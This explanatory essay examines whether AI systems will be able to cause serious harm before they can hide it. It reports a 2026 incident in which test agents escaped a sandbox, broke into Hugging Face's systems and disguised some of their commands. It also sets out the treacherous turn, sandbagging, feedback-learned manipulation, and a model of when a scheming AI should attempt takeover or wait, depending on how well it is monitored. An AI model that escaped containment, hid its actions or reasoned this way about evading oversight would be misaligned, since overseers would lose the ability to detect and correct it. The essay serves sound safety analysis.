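# The window in which AI systems can do serious harm but cannot yet hide it

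## What the window is and why it matters

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on July 20.

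An agent here is a language model that runs software and works through many steps without a person directing each one. The agents in this case were skilled enough to do damage but not stealthy enough to hide it. Some researchers expect AI development to pass through a stage like this, in which systems can cause serious harm but cannot yet reliably hide it, so people get warnings while they can still act on them. Others expect a dangerous system to behave well until it can win, or to deceive competently from its first attempt. The open questions are which group is right and, if the stage exists, how long it lasts.

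### Misalignment, scheming and the treacherous turn

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, distinguishes misalignment, which causes harm despite good human intentions, from misuse, where a person deliberately directs an AI towards harm.

The term covers a wide range of behaviour. Reward hacking is at the mild end, where a system finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI's old example is a boat-racing program that circled to collect the same targets and never finished the course. Scheming is at the far end, where a system secretly and strategically pursues misaligned aims while appearing to cooperate. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, places current cases in a grey area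 between unintentional harmful acts and persistent harmful goals. The July break-in falls somewhere in that area, since OpenAI names cheating on the test as a primary driver. A reward hacker often has no reason to hide from people, so how visibly it cheats is weak evidence about how well a schemer would hide.

The best-known account of a dangerous AI system that gives no warning is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his story, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group builds a far more general system and tests it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). It cooperates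 better as it gets smarter, so the researchers let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins reshaping the world to suit its own values. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

Two motives can produce the pattern, according to *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. A weak system gets more from cooperation and trade than it could get by force, and it has reason to appear friendly so that programmers do not shut it down or change its goals. Both motives lapse when it can take what it wants and resist a shutdown. (The opposite scenario, in which an AI reveals its bad aims before it learns to hide them, goes by the name "sordid stumble".)

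Bostrom warned against reading his model too narrowly, and two of his variants are a problem for anyone counting on warnings. In one, the system has nothing to hide until very late. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by being helpful and pleasant and by earning money, so it does. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, no monitor could have detected deception, because there was none.

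In the other variant, the AI does not care about its own survival and expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals, so it deliberately malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way. The engineers take it apart, believe they have learned something, and trust the next system more. Bostrom offered this as a possibility, not a forecast, but it means that a visible failure could be a deception.

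### Two edges and three possible orders

The intermediate window is the range of capability in which a system can cause serious harm but cannot reliably hide its misbehaviour. Its lower edge, *h*, is the level at which serious harm becomes possible, and its upper edge, *c*, is the level at which reliable concealment becomes possible. The window exists only if *h* is lower than *c*, and its width is the gap between them.

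How good a system must be at hiding to do it "reliably" depends on how often it misbehaves. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of hiding each forbidden act, independently of the others. Over a hundred acts, the probability that none comes to light is about 0.003%. At 99% per act it is about 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. A system that misbehaves often therefore needs to be extremely good at hiding before it leaves the window, while a system that needs only one decisive act can manage with much less, so no single value of *c* covers both.

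Both edges of the window also depend partly on conditions outside the system. OpenAI runs monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), but it did not run them on the evaluations from which the July agents escaped. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. How hard the agents were to catch therefore depended on the monitoring as well as on their skills. The lower edge depends on access, since a model with no access to tools or networks can do less harm than the same model with both.

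Putting harm and concealment on one scale is also a simplification. Breaking into a server takes technical skill, and hiding the break-in takes that skill plus some knowledge of what the overseers check and how they reason. Models improve at different abilities at different speeds, so they could become able to do serious harm before or after they become able to hide it.

If AI systems become able to do serious harm before they can hide it, there will be a window in which their misbehaviour is serious enough to get attention and visible enough for someone to stop it.

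If a system learns to hide its misbehaviour before it can do serious harm, people may catch some clumsy deception early on, but only over small matters that are easy to dismiss. By the time the system can do serious harm, it already hides its misbehaviour well, and a treacherous turn becomes a real possibility.

If AI systems become able to do serious harm and to hide it at the same time, the window will be too short to use or won't exist at all. The severity scale for loss of control over AI proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, looks a little like this. IST's *Q&A* (2026) explains that at the third of the scale's five levels, several danger signals may converge but people can still correct course. At the fourth, active concealment and real harm may both be present, and the ability to reverse the situation may start to fail. The scale was built to tell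 policymakers when to intervene, so it doesn't predict that the two capabilities will appear at the same moment. But on this scale, if policymakers waited for harm before intervening, concealment might have started by then too.

Some writers end the window at the point where an AI could take over, rather than where it could hide. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a narrow range in which an AI could do a lot of damage but still fail to take over. The two limits can be far apart. A system might hide well long before it could overpower anyone, and during that time Bostrom's AI would wait. Or a system might become strong enough to take over while still bad at hiding, and then detecting it would no longer help.

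Even a wide window guarantees nothing about behaviour. A schemer inside it might recognise its own limits and do nothing at all.

### Three kinds of clumsiness

When people catch an AI misbehaving, one of three possible explanations is that it could not have hidden the act. Each explanation has different implications for the window's upper edge.

The system may not know that the act is forbidden. One of the July agents hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a go-ahead from another agent as permission. As far as a system in that position can tell, it has nothing to conceal, so its openness is almost no evidence of how well it can hide. This kind of ignorance or bad judgement about authority should become less common as models get better at understanding their instructions and their situation.

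Or the system may know and not think to hide it. Another agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then carried on. The evidence doesn't show that this agent was unable to keep quiet. It was concentrating on its task, which did not include hiding anything from people. Cotra (2026) makes this point about the whole incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She helped investigate it in an independent inquiry by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. She thinks the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky and could easily have been sneakier if they had aimed to fool human investigators.

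Lastly, the system may try to hide the act and fail. Cotra's team found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. She describes these cases as relatively obvious, small-scale tests. The disguises were aimed at the test's automated scorer, though a human reviewer would read the same transcripts.

Only failed concealment bears directly on the window's upper edge, but it is also the kind of evidence that observers count least reliably, because they see only the attempts that failed. Cotra says her team could not rule out more extensive disguises, which might have been harder to detect by design. The known failures therefore show that some attempts at concealment fail, but not what share.

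Systems that don't think to hide may give the least reason for optimism. Ignorance and incompetence should fade more or less gradually as models gain knowledge and skill. But carelessness could end without any gain in ability, through a change in what the system attends to. An observer who used careless systems to estimate the window's upper edge would place it too high.

### What counts as a warning shot

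Writers on both sides use the term "warning shot" to mean different things. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the term's first use in the AI safety literature to the researcher Paul Christiano in 2019. It defines a warning shot as an AI-caused event that greatly raises concern about existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. It compares such an event to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which changed how Americans saw nuclear power.

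People disagree about how much has to go wrong for an event to count as a warning shot. Some researchers include deception that a developer discovers in the laboratory, since it might be enough to bring experts into agreement. Others reserve the term for a deployed model that causes obvious harm in the real world. Still others require deaths or millions of dollars in losses, because they think a warning shot has to persuade people whom ordinary evidence has not. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, even lists a definition that requires a global catastrophe. The same page also defines two terms for milder events. A "warning sign" is any event that raises concern, and a "fire alarm" creates common knowledge that it is time to act and socially acceptable to do so.

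The LessWrong question instead defines a warning shot by its effect, as an event that changes the outlook of a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers. This standard can be very hard to meet. If most sceptics have to change their minds, even COVID-19 may not count as a warning shot about engineered pandemics, although AISafety.info suggests it could.

How the July break-in is classified depends heavily on the choice of standard. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and it easily meets the laboratory standard. The deployed-model standard is harder to apply, because the model mainly responsible was an unreleased OpenAI research model but the break-in harmed an outside company. It fails the strictest standards because nobody died.

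A workable middle definition of a warning shot is a visible, survivable failure that shows a danger. The shot is weak if the harm is limited, and strong if the failure is an unsuccessful attempt to take control. This distinction resolves some of the disagreement. Someone who says "there will be no warning shots" may be thinking of failed takeovers, while the person arguing back expects a steady run of frauds and break-ins, and they could both be right. The remaining disagreement is about whether weak shots would make people much more careful.

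In a passage quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the essayist Gwern argues that the term "warning shot" is circular. He says that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, by definition, so a sceptic can always dismiss it as a minor bug that somebody patched. If something bad does happen, people call it a disaster. The event that is supposed to persuade a sceptic is therefore whichever event persuades him. This is a fair objection to definitions that require an event to change minds. It has less force if a warning shot is defined by the danger it shows, because then an event can be a warning shot even if most people ignored it.

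### Learning from failures, or getting it right beforehand

If the window exists, developers can make AI safer as engineers make most things safer, by watching it fail and fixing the fault. OpenAI's response to the July incident is an example, because each measure addresses a fault that somebody saw. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. It is building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it has told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. METR wants the whole industry to work like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which the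 big developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or reported false results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

If there is no window, none of this applies to the failures that matter most. Nobody would notice a misaligned system's first serious act in time, or nobody could undo it. Developers would therefore have to get their safeguards right before running such a system, relying on theory and on tests of weaker models. But good test results also reassured the researchers in Bostrom's story. Someone who believes there is no window has much stronger reasons to slow development until the theory is better, and to put less trust in a good record so far.

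There is also a middle case, in which the window exists but people waste it. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the message board was, and the evaluations resumed. Some failures would be hard to learn from even if everyone paid attention. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* considers a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI's help. It could burden society so heavily that governments had no capacity to regulate AI, while AI development continued at nearly the same pace, and it is not clear that anyone would trace the pandemic to AI. Cotra is not sure that another warning as clear as July's will come before it is too late, because later groups of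 agents could be better at hiding their actions and companies could gloss over what they find.

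## Why deceivers might start out as bad ones

The main reason to expect a window is that hiding misbehaviour is a skill, and skills take practice. On this view, a misaligned system that starts lying to its overseers will lie badly at first, so they will catch it.

### The argument from difficulty

Lying successfully to an attentive overseer takes abilities that telling the truth does not. The liar has to model what the overseer already believes, what she can check and what would make her suspicious. It also has to keep its story consistent. True statements agree with one another because they all describe the same world, but a false one has to be made to fit every other false one and every fact the overseer can look up. Ten lies on one subject make 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and a hundred make 4,950. Finally, the liar has to anticipate future evidence, because next week's logs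 could contradict a story that holds up today.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly lists perception, planning and performing as the capabilities a system must have before it can deceive.

If these abilities improve gradually, there should be a period in which a system has a reason to deceive and enough ability to try, but not enough to succeed. During that period its overseers are still smarter than it is, and they control its training. They see through an early lie and retrain the system or shut it down. Even if some lies succeeded, a few exposed ones would be enough to show developers that systems built this way can have aims nobody intended.

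The argument that deceivers might start out as bad ones requires a system to have a reason to lie before it becomes good at lying. If a system learns to deceive well as a by-product of learning to reason, and only later has something to hide, its first lie could be a good one. There is some evidence that deceptive skill does develop this way. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that models' capacity to induce false beliefs in other agents grew along with their reasoning ability, although nothing in their training selected for deception. This fits the claim that the skill grows gradually, but counts against the claim that systems will have a motive to lie while they are still bad at it.

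The argument also depends on the clumsy phase happening where people can see it. *AI Deception* (2023), an older survey with the same short title, includes the case of Pluribus, a poker program from Meta that bluffed human players into folding. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, so it made its beginner's mistakes before it faced a person. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and a good deal of that text is competent lying, so they may never go through a clumsy phase at all.

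Finally, even a clumsy lie is likely to be caught only if somebody checks it. The same 2023 survey describes how GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots) by claiming to have a vision disability. The lie was simple, but the person had little reason to doubt it.

### Goertzel's claim about faking values

Ben Goertzel, who has long worked towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities at the human level), argued that a young AI would mostly not end up lying about its values, even badly, because acquiring human values is much easier for a system with limited resources than faking them.

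People usually date the argument to a journal article, Goertzel's *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016). The sentences they quote also appear in an essay he wrote for the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which publishes the journal. There he called his detailed discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "soon to be published", and his review of the book, which has the same title, came out in 2015, so the argument seems slightly older than its usual date. It is also separate from the review, in which Goertzel mainly complains that Bostrom treats the dangers of reward-maximising systems as dangers of AI in general.

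Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis concerns a system whose intelligence grows from below the human level up to it. He thinks the system will very likely reach that level with values that actually govern what it does if two conditions hold. The first is that people teach it some variety of human values, with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, through real dealings with it and not only in the abstract. The second is that it has little computing power beyond what it needs to do the minimum its teachers ask.

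Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky point out that human values are complex, so an AI picked at random would be unlikely to share them. Goertzel's main argument in reply is that anything so complex is also hard to fake, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He compares the AI to people who settle in a foreign culture and very often end up sincerely adopting its ways. He also points to mirror neurons, brain cells that he describes as letting a person model other minds with the machinery that runs her own. Reusing the machinery saves resources, and he thinks it works much more easily when the two minds share values.

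The essay grew out of an argument by another researcher, Richard Loosemore. Suppose an AI stacks blocks on request, writes a sonnet, and can explain why a change to the first line would spoil the metre. Its programmers then tell it to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that an AI so poor at working out what people mean would have failed the earlier tests. Goertzel did not fully follow his reasoning but shared the intuition. The argument is a good one for systems that misunderstand their instructions, but a system that understood its teachers perfectly and had some other aim could pass every one of those tests.

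### Who named the sordid stumble

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) coined the phrase "sordid stumble" in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* for Goertzel's view, in which an AI gives away its bad aims before it can hide them. They noted that he had not named the view.

In the middle stage of Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI successfully pretends to share people's values but cannot yet take control. Goertzel disputes this stage because he expects people to see through the pretence while they are still smarter than the AI and in charge of it.

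In Baum and colleagues' reconstruction, the stumble happens because the AI misbehaves before it learns that people object to the behaviour, and before it learns to fake the behaviour they want. Not knowing what people object to made sense for the young AGI that Goertzel had in mind, which would learn human values through its dealings with people. Today's language models have read a vast amount about what people object to before they first act as agents. They still misjudge particular cases, as one of the July agents did when it took another agent's go-ahead for permission, but their stumble has to come mostly from being bad at faking.

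### Is faking really more expensive?

Goertzel's claim is about how much a system needs in order to hold human values or to fake them. A system that holds them must know what people want and be disposed to act on it. A system that fakes them needs the same knowledge, plus an aim of its own and some way of telling when to stop pretending, which may not add much. The hard part is misbehaving in secret along the way, since each new act needs a cover story that fits all the earlier ones. An AI that behaves perfectly until the day it stops has only one lie to maintain, about its motives, and its logs would contain no evidence against it. Goertzel's web of lies is therefore a problem for an AI that repeatedly misbehaves in secret, but hardly for one that waits.

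Goertzel's condition about resources also fits current systems poorly, because developers let their models write long chains of thought, which is more than the minimum needed to satisfy a teacher. He also set aside AI built purely on reinforcement learning because he thought it was too inefficient to be a sensible route to AGI. He was partly right, since today's models learn from text first. But developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to turn those models into agents, and the July break-in came largely from agents trying to cheat on a test. He did allow that his thesis might be truer of some designs than of others.

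*Treacherous Turn* adds that many tasks reward a system for being smarter and more capable in general, while relatively few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has. If ability is easier to instil than the right values, a system might become good at deceiving while its values are still wrong, which would make the stumble less likely.

### What the stumble was worth to the people who named it

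Baum and colleagues thought the stumble much more plausible than the treacherous turn and weighted them 0.9 and 0.1. They argued that AI in 2017 could learn a complex task such as recognising faces but was nowhere near outwitting people with a web of lies. They also expected bad behaviour to show up early enough for people to contain it. The first reason is much weaker now, because GPT-4 lied to a stranger six years later, though a single lie is much simpler than the web of lies they described.

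They put the weights into a risk model that multiplies six probabilities together. They set three of the six to 1 because those have nothing to do with the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. The rest are the chances that people fail to contain the AI, that they fail to give it safe goals, and that it fails to develop safe goals for itself. They put the chance that containment fails at 0.6 if Bostrom is right and 0.5 if Goertzel is. With their weights for all three disputes, the chance of catastrophe is about 25%.

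That estimate depends very little on the stumble. If Baum and colleagues' other numbers stay fixed, someone certain of the stumble gets about 25%, and someone certain of the treacherous turn gets about 30%. The gap is small because they assumed it would be, reasoning that judging an AI's values is only one part of containing it, alongside the speed of its development and the strength of its confinement. Someone who thinks early exposure is what makes containment possible would choose a wider gap and get a very different answer. Baum and colleagues had low confidence in all these figures and offered them as illustrations.

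The caveat about human effort is more useful than the numbers, because whether a liar gets caught depends on how hard people try to catch it as well as on its skill. Even if early deceivers are bad at deception, we may not catch them if nobody is trying to.

### Shah's comparison with people

In a 2020 online discussion, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that deceptive AI systems might be exposed early. He was responding to Evan Hubinger, who thought a warning shot for deception was unlikely. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be very similar to one another, so if one were deceptive, the rest probably would be too, and they could all wait and defect together. Shah objected that this assumes a deceptive system must also be able to hide its deception, and he saw no reason to expect that.

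He thought the prediction of no warning depended on a sudden jump in ability, with AI systems as a group going from barely managing any deception to coordinating a competent treacherous turn. In his view, the usual reasons for expecting gradual progress apply to a whole population of systems as well as to a single one.

Shah's main evidence was human behavior. Some people deceive others without being able to take over the world, so he asked why anyone should expect AI systems to wait until they could. One possible answer is that copies of an AI lack the variation found among people. Shah replied that he expected AI systems to differ from one another much more than humans do, partly because people grow up in fairly similar environments while developers adapt AI systems to very different tasks. That reply looks weaker in 2026, because one model, running as a group of agents that took direction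 from one another, was mainly responsible for the July break-in.

Shah's example was an AI that talks a company's chief executive into handing over all the firm's money and then spends it on something else. He was not mainly thinking of failed takeovers. The lie works, but people catch the AI because the money is gone. In Goertzel's mechanism the lying itself is poor, whereas Shah's does not depend on the AI being a beginner. A system has to hide the consequences of its acts as well as its intentions, and some consequences are very hard to hide. Shah's argument therefore holds up better than Goertzel's as models become more fluent, but it requires the system to do something harmful that people notice while they can still respond.

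Hubinger partly agreed. He said that if a deceptive system was too clumsy to hide, its developers would presumably discover it in training and not release it. Shah counted that as a warning shot and Hubinger did not, so their disagreement about clumsy systems was mostly over the term. Shah also accepted the reply of another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, that there might never be a failed takeover before a successful one, just as mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. But Shah did not think that told us much about the future.

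### Shah's credences

When the argument stalled, Kokotajlo proposed that they put numbers on warning shots of different sizes, and Shah did so.

| Size of the event | Shah's credence | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little increase in caution | Already happened | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it appears to be grasping it |
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to reputation and trust | 95% | An assistant pretends not to know how to use a scheduling tool because it has always used email; a cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug |
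| Moderate, comparable to things the law punishes | 90% | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money or runs a Ponzi scheme |
| Major, with a lot of damage and huge news coverage | 60% | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides its plans from all humans, including its users |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% | None given; he left out attempts that other AI systems thwart |

Shah's estimates are conditional. He assumed that AI progress would have no sudden jumps and, for each row, that people would still not have solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems able to cause that much damage on purpose were doing a significant share of the work. Without the second condition his numbers would be lower, because he saw some chance that people would fix the problem first or that there had never been one. He said he gave 20% mostly because he could not settle the question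 and did not want to give an extreme number.

The table also covers more than clumsy lying. Another of his moderate examples is an AI that helps minors find online shops selling drugs and alcohol, which is a failure of its restrictions and involves no deception. The AI that blows up a building hides its plan until the explosion. So a reader can accept every number in the table and still think that AI systems will be good liars from early on. The July break-in probably belongs in the 90% row, since the law punishes people who break into a company's computers, but the agents involved mostly did not try to deceive anybody.

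### A deceiver with no first lie

Goertzel and Shah both picture deception as something a system attempts, well or badly. The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Michaël Trazzi, who have written about the treacherous turn, describe a system that becomes manipulative without ever attempting to deceive.

They imagine a company that chooses the news that billions of people see. After accusations of bias, it promises to show only unbiased stories and trains a machine-learning system to keep the promise. Users can label a story as biased or unbiased, and the system learns from the labels. But the users have biases, so the system learns to appear unbiased. That goal already differs from the company's on the first day of training, when the system is still very simple.

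In their model, the system chooses stories so as to minimise the expected value of

$$\sum_{h \in H}\;\sum_{j=t}^{t+\tau} b\big(\pi(j,h);\,\theta_j^h\big)$$

Here $H$ is the set of users and $t$ is today. The function $\pi(j,h)$ selects the story that user $h$ sees on day $j$, and $\theta_j^h$ is that user's beliefs on that day. The bias score $b$ measures how biased the story seems to someone with those beliefs. The system plans $\tau \geq 1$ days ahead. It has today's stories but must predict later ones, so it minimises an expected value.

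The incentive to manipulate arises because $\theta$, the user's beliefs, can change over time. A story on Monday can change the beliefs with which a user judges Tuesday's story. A system that plans ahead can gain by changing those beliefs, while one that optimizes only for today must take them as given and can do no better than flatter them.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a certain user gives an ordinary feed a bias score of 0.3 a day. One outrageously slanted story would score 1, but it would make everything after it look so fair by comparison that the daily score fell to 0.1. After two days, the total would be higher with the outrageous story than without it, at 1.1 against 0.6. From the fifth day it would be lower, and after a month it would be 3.9 against 9. Armstrong and Trazzi suggest much the same trick, in which one clearly biased story placed among twenty others gets those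 twenty labeled "unbiased".

They describe the system's progress in four steps:

1. By trial and error, the system comes across pairings of story and user that get low bias scores. It detects that people with certain beliefs are easy to satisfy.
2. It detects that certain stories push people's beliefs strongly in particular directions.
3. It combines the two, and learns to push certain types of people towards the beliefs that are easy to satisfy.
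4. With enough experience it does this for everyone, using one general strategy that adapts to each person. People with opposite politics get different slanted stories for the same purpose.

The system does not switch from honesty to lying at any step, and nothing inside it has to correspond to a decision to deceive. Step 4 is a more general version of what it was doing at step 1, so an overseer waiting for a beginner's obvious lie will never see one.

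Armstrong and Trazzi think that a system could learn to hide its abilities in the same way. In their example, an AI secretly writes news summaries until whistleblowers reveal that no humans are involved, which infuriates readers. The AI learns from their feedback to make its stories more obviously artificial, because readers who can tell that a machine wrote a story do not feel cheated and rate it higher. In effect, it learns to write worse than it can, so anyone who judged its abilities from its stories would underestimate them, even though it never intended to mislead anyone.

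### Forcing the newsfeed into view

One reader replied that developers could test for the behaviour by putting the system in a world of toy humans whom an AI could manipulate in ways the developers would detect. The system would then have to either manipulate the toy humans and get caught, or hold back so that the developers trusted it more. Holding back would be a treacherous turn, which requires planning that the newsfeed system does not do.

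This is a good reply to the example as it stands, because a system that merely follows its training signal has no reason to act differently in a test. But the toy humans have to resemble real users closely enough for the learned tricks to work on them. If they don't, the system will look harmless without deceiving anyone, and the developers will wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The developers also have to suspect a problem in the first place, at a time when their only measure of bias is improving every week.

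Another reply was that the newsfeed learns a deceptive policy without learning the concept of deception, which a treacherous turn normally requires. Another participant agreed that scenarios like this one do not naturally lead to a treacherous turn. Armstrong and Trazzi have therefore shown that a manipulative AI need not stumble, but not that it would go on to make a treacherous turn. Their system could still do a lot of damage to people's beliefs while remaining a newsfeed.

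The system's manipulation stays hidden largely because the users' labels are both the training signal and the only alarm. Whatever improves the system's score also silences the alarm, so the system needs no skill at hiding. If the company also paid independent reviewers to compare the stories with the facts, or surveyed users' beliefs over time, and kept the results out of training, the manipulation would leave traces that the system had never learned to remove. Feeding those results back into training would restore the original problem. Armstrong and Trazzi make a related point about the stumble, warning that it would be disastrous to restart and adjust an AI after each alarm until the alarm stopped.

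### Which deceptions give themselves away

The argument that deception is difficult works best for a system that misbehaves repeatedly, knows that people would object, and has to explain its actions to someone who checks. An AI that embezzles from a company with competent auditors, for example, has to keep many false statements consistent with each other and with records it does not control. If it gets better at this gradually, some of its early attempts should visibly fail, and auditors can notice the missing money even if its lies are convincing.

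The argument is weaker for a single lie to a stranger, such as GPT-4's. The model has no other lies to keep consistent and nobody is checking, so the period when it lies badly may be very short, or may have ended during training. Isolated lies like this are probably a poor guide to whether the same model could sustain a long deception against people looking for one.

The expectation that early deceivers will be clumsy does not apply to manipulation that a system learns from feedback, because a system that does not intend to conceal anything makes no clumsy attempts to do so. People can still discover this kind of manipulation early, but only with a measure that the system has not learned to satisfy. A developer who relies on catching clumsy lies would miss it.

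The hardest case is the sleeper, a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to act on its real motives. It lies only about those motives and leaves nothing for an auditor to find. Goertzel would say that such a system is unlikely to exist, because one taught human values would really hold them. If he is wrong, the difficulty of lying does little to expose a sleeper, and whether people get a warning depends on whether it acts too early.

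## Whether a weak schemer would act or wait

A weak schemer gives people a warning only if it acts. If it knows its overseers would catch it, it can stay hidden by doing its work well, which takes no skill at deception. How many warnings people get therefore depends partly on what a weak schemer expects to gain by waiting.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a schemer wants to take control and can try either now or later. If it tries and fails, people always catch it and shut it down. Let $p_1$ be the chance that an attempt now would succeed, and $p_2$ the chance that a later one would. Let $s$ be the chance that the system, or a successor sharing its aims, survives until then. Acting now beats waiting when

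$$p_1 > s\,p_2$$

Suppose a schemer has a 1% chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 50% chance if it survives to act later. It acts now only if its chance of surviving that long is below 2%. If that chance is 10%, waiting succeeds 5% of the time, five times as often as acting now.

A schemer with a low chance of success now may still act, because it compares that chance with its chance later. If the later chance were also low, say 2%, the same schemer would act whenever $s$ was below 50%.

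The value of $s$ can fall quickly as developers replace their models. Suppose each new model has an even chance of sharing the old one's aims. After five generations $s$ is about 3%, and after six it is about 1.6%. On these numbers, a schemer should wait if it expects its real opportunity two generations from now, and act if it expects it six generations from now.

The assumption that people catch every failure also matters. If they noticed only half of the failed attempts, the schemer would often get its later chance anyway, and it would act whenever $s$ was below about 4%. If they noticed one in ten, the threshold would rise to about 18%. So poor monitoring encourages early attempts and leaves most of them undetected. Better monitoring discourages such attempts, but people then learn less about which systems would have tried.

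### Reasons to act early

The most common argument for early attempts is that developers replace their models often. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a question posted on LessWrong, describes an AI with roughly 70% to 120% of human ability that could best reach its goal by destroying humanity. An attempt would probably fail. But people may discard the AI when they finish testing it, and it knows that more capable AIs are coming and probably won't share its goal, so it should try while it can. A failed attempt might kill 100,000 people, which the questioner hopes would make everyone else more careful.

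Only a very low $s$ gives the AI a reason to hurry. The questioner adds that trying could be worthwhile at long odds because success would be worth so much to the AI. But success would be worth about as much later, so its value cancels out when comparing acting now with waiting.

Training might also change a schemer's goals while leaving the system in use, and a schemer that cares only about its present goals would count that as a loss much like being shut down. One argument against this happening is that a schemer that behaves well to get good scores would get the same scores whatever it secretly wanted, so training wouldn't favor a different goal. But by the same reasoning, training wouldn't favor the original goal either, so the goal could drift as a side effect of other changes. A schemer that expected slow drift might accept some of it to wait for better odds of success, but one that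 expected fast drift would have to act early.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a model expecting to lose its values before it can take over might make a partial attempt out of desperation, such as seizing a laboratory and giving itself computing power. It also notes that current AI abilities are uneven, so a system might be superb at breaking into computers but poor at predicting how people would respond, and mistake a bad plan for a good one. The essay claims only that warning shots are more likely than early arguments about AI safety implied, not that they are likely overall.

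Misjudging its chances makes a schemer act early only if it overrates its present chances relative to its future ones. A system that believes its present chance is 10% when it is really 1% will act whenever $s$ is below 20%, ten times the correct threshold. But a system that overrates both its present and future chances by the same factor will make the same choice as a well-informed one. Many overconfident people put things off because they are sure they will succeed later, and an overconfident AI might too.

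### The most overconfident schemer goes first

If there are many schemers, people don't need the typical one to make a mistake. titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that the worst forecaster among them will attack first and give the others away. (The title refers to a video in which a player in an online game charges at the monsters while his team is still planning.)

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, illustrated this with toy simulations. A thousand AIs are secretly plotting, and each estimates how many years it must prepare to have, say, an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years, so most of these AIs would win if they followed their own plans. But the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate, most often after about 3.8 years, and in no run is it anywhere near ready.

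With ten schemers, the most likely time of the first attack moves to about 7.5 years, and the attack is still almost always premature. With three, the first attack has a decent chance of coming on time. titotal judged it equally likely to come four or more years early, but the stated distribution gives about 12.5% for an on-time attack and 7% for one that early.

In another version, developers release AIs one after another over five years. As the AIs improve, the preparation time they actually need falls from 10 years to 1, and their estimates of it get more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the AIs with the worst estimates were released first.

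These results depend heavily on the AIs making their mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same mistake, so they would in effect provide only one estimate, with an even chance of being too low. titotal thinks there will be many schemers that make different mistakes, particularly if successive versions of a product count as different AIs. A version that rebelled too soon could get the company shut down before it built the version that would have won.

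titotal also considers schemers too cautious to attack without near certainty, and replies that not all of them would be. An AI that cared only about expected value might attack at odds of a million to one. By the inequality above it would do so only if waiting offered even worse odds, but titotal expects that to be common, because a schemer that waits risks discovery, a ban on AI or the arrival of a stronger rival. One failed attack could also set off others. When people discovered the first schemer they would start looking for more, which would lower $s$ for all the rest at once. In titotal's story, an AI hired to build a car factory kills several people to hide a biological laboratory in the basement, and when the news breaks, several dozen apparently well-behaved AIs go rogue within a short time.

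### Would a successor want the same thing?

Hubinger's argument against expecting warnings is that there won't be many different schemers. He expected advanced AI systems to resemble one another, mainly for economic reasons. Training a leading system costs far more than running it, so its owner would run many copies, and most other organisations would rent or buy it. A rival that insisted on building its own, such as a government with security concerns, would copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would then use the first systems to help build later ones, which would tend to inherit the first systems' aims.

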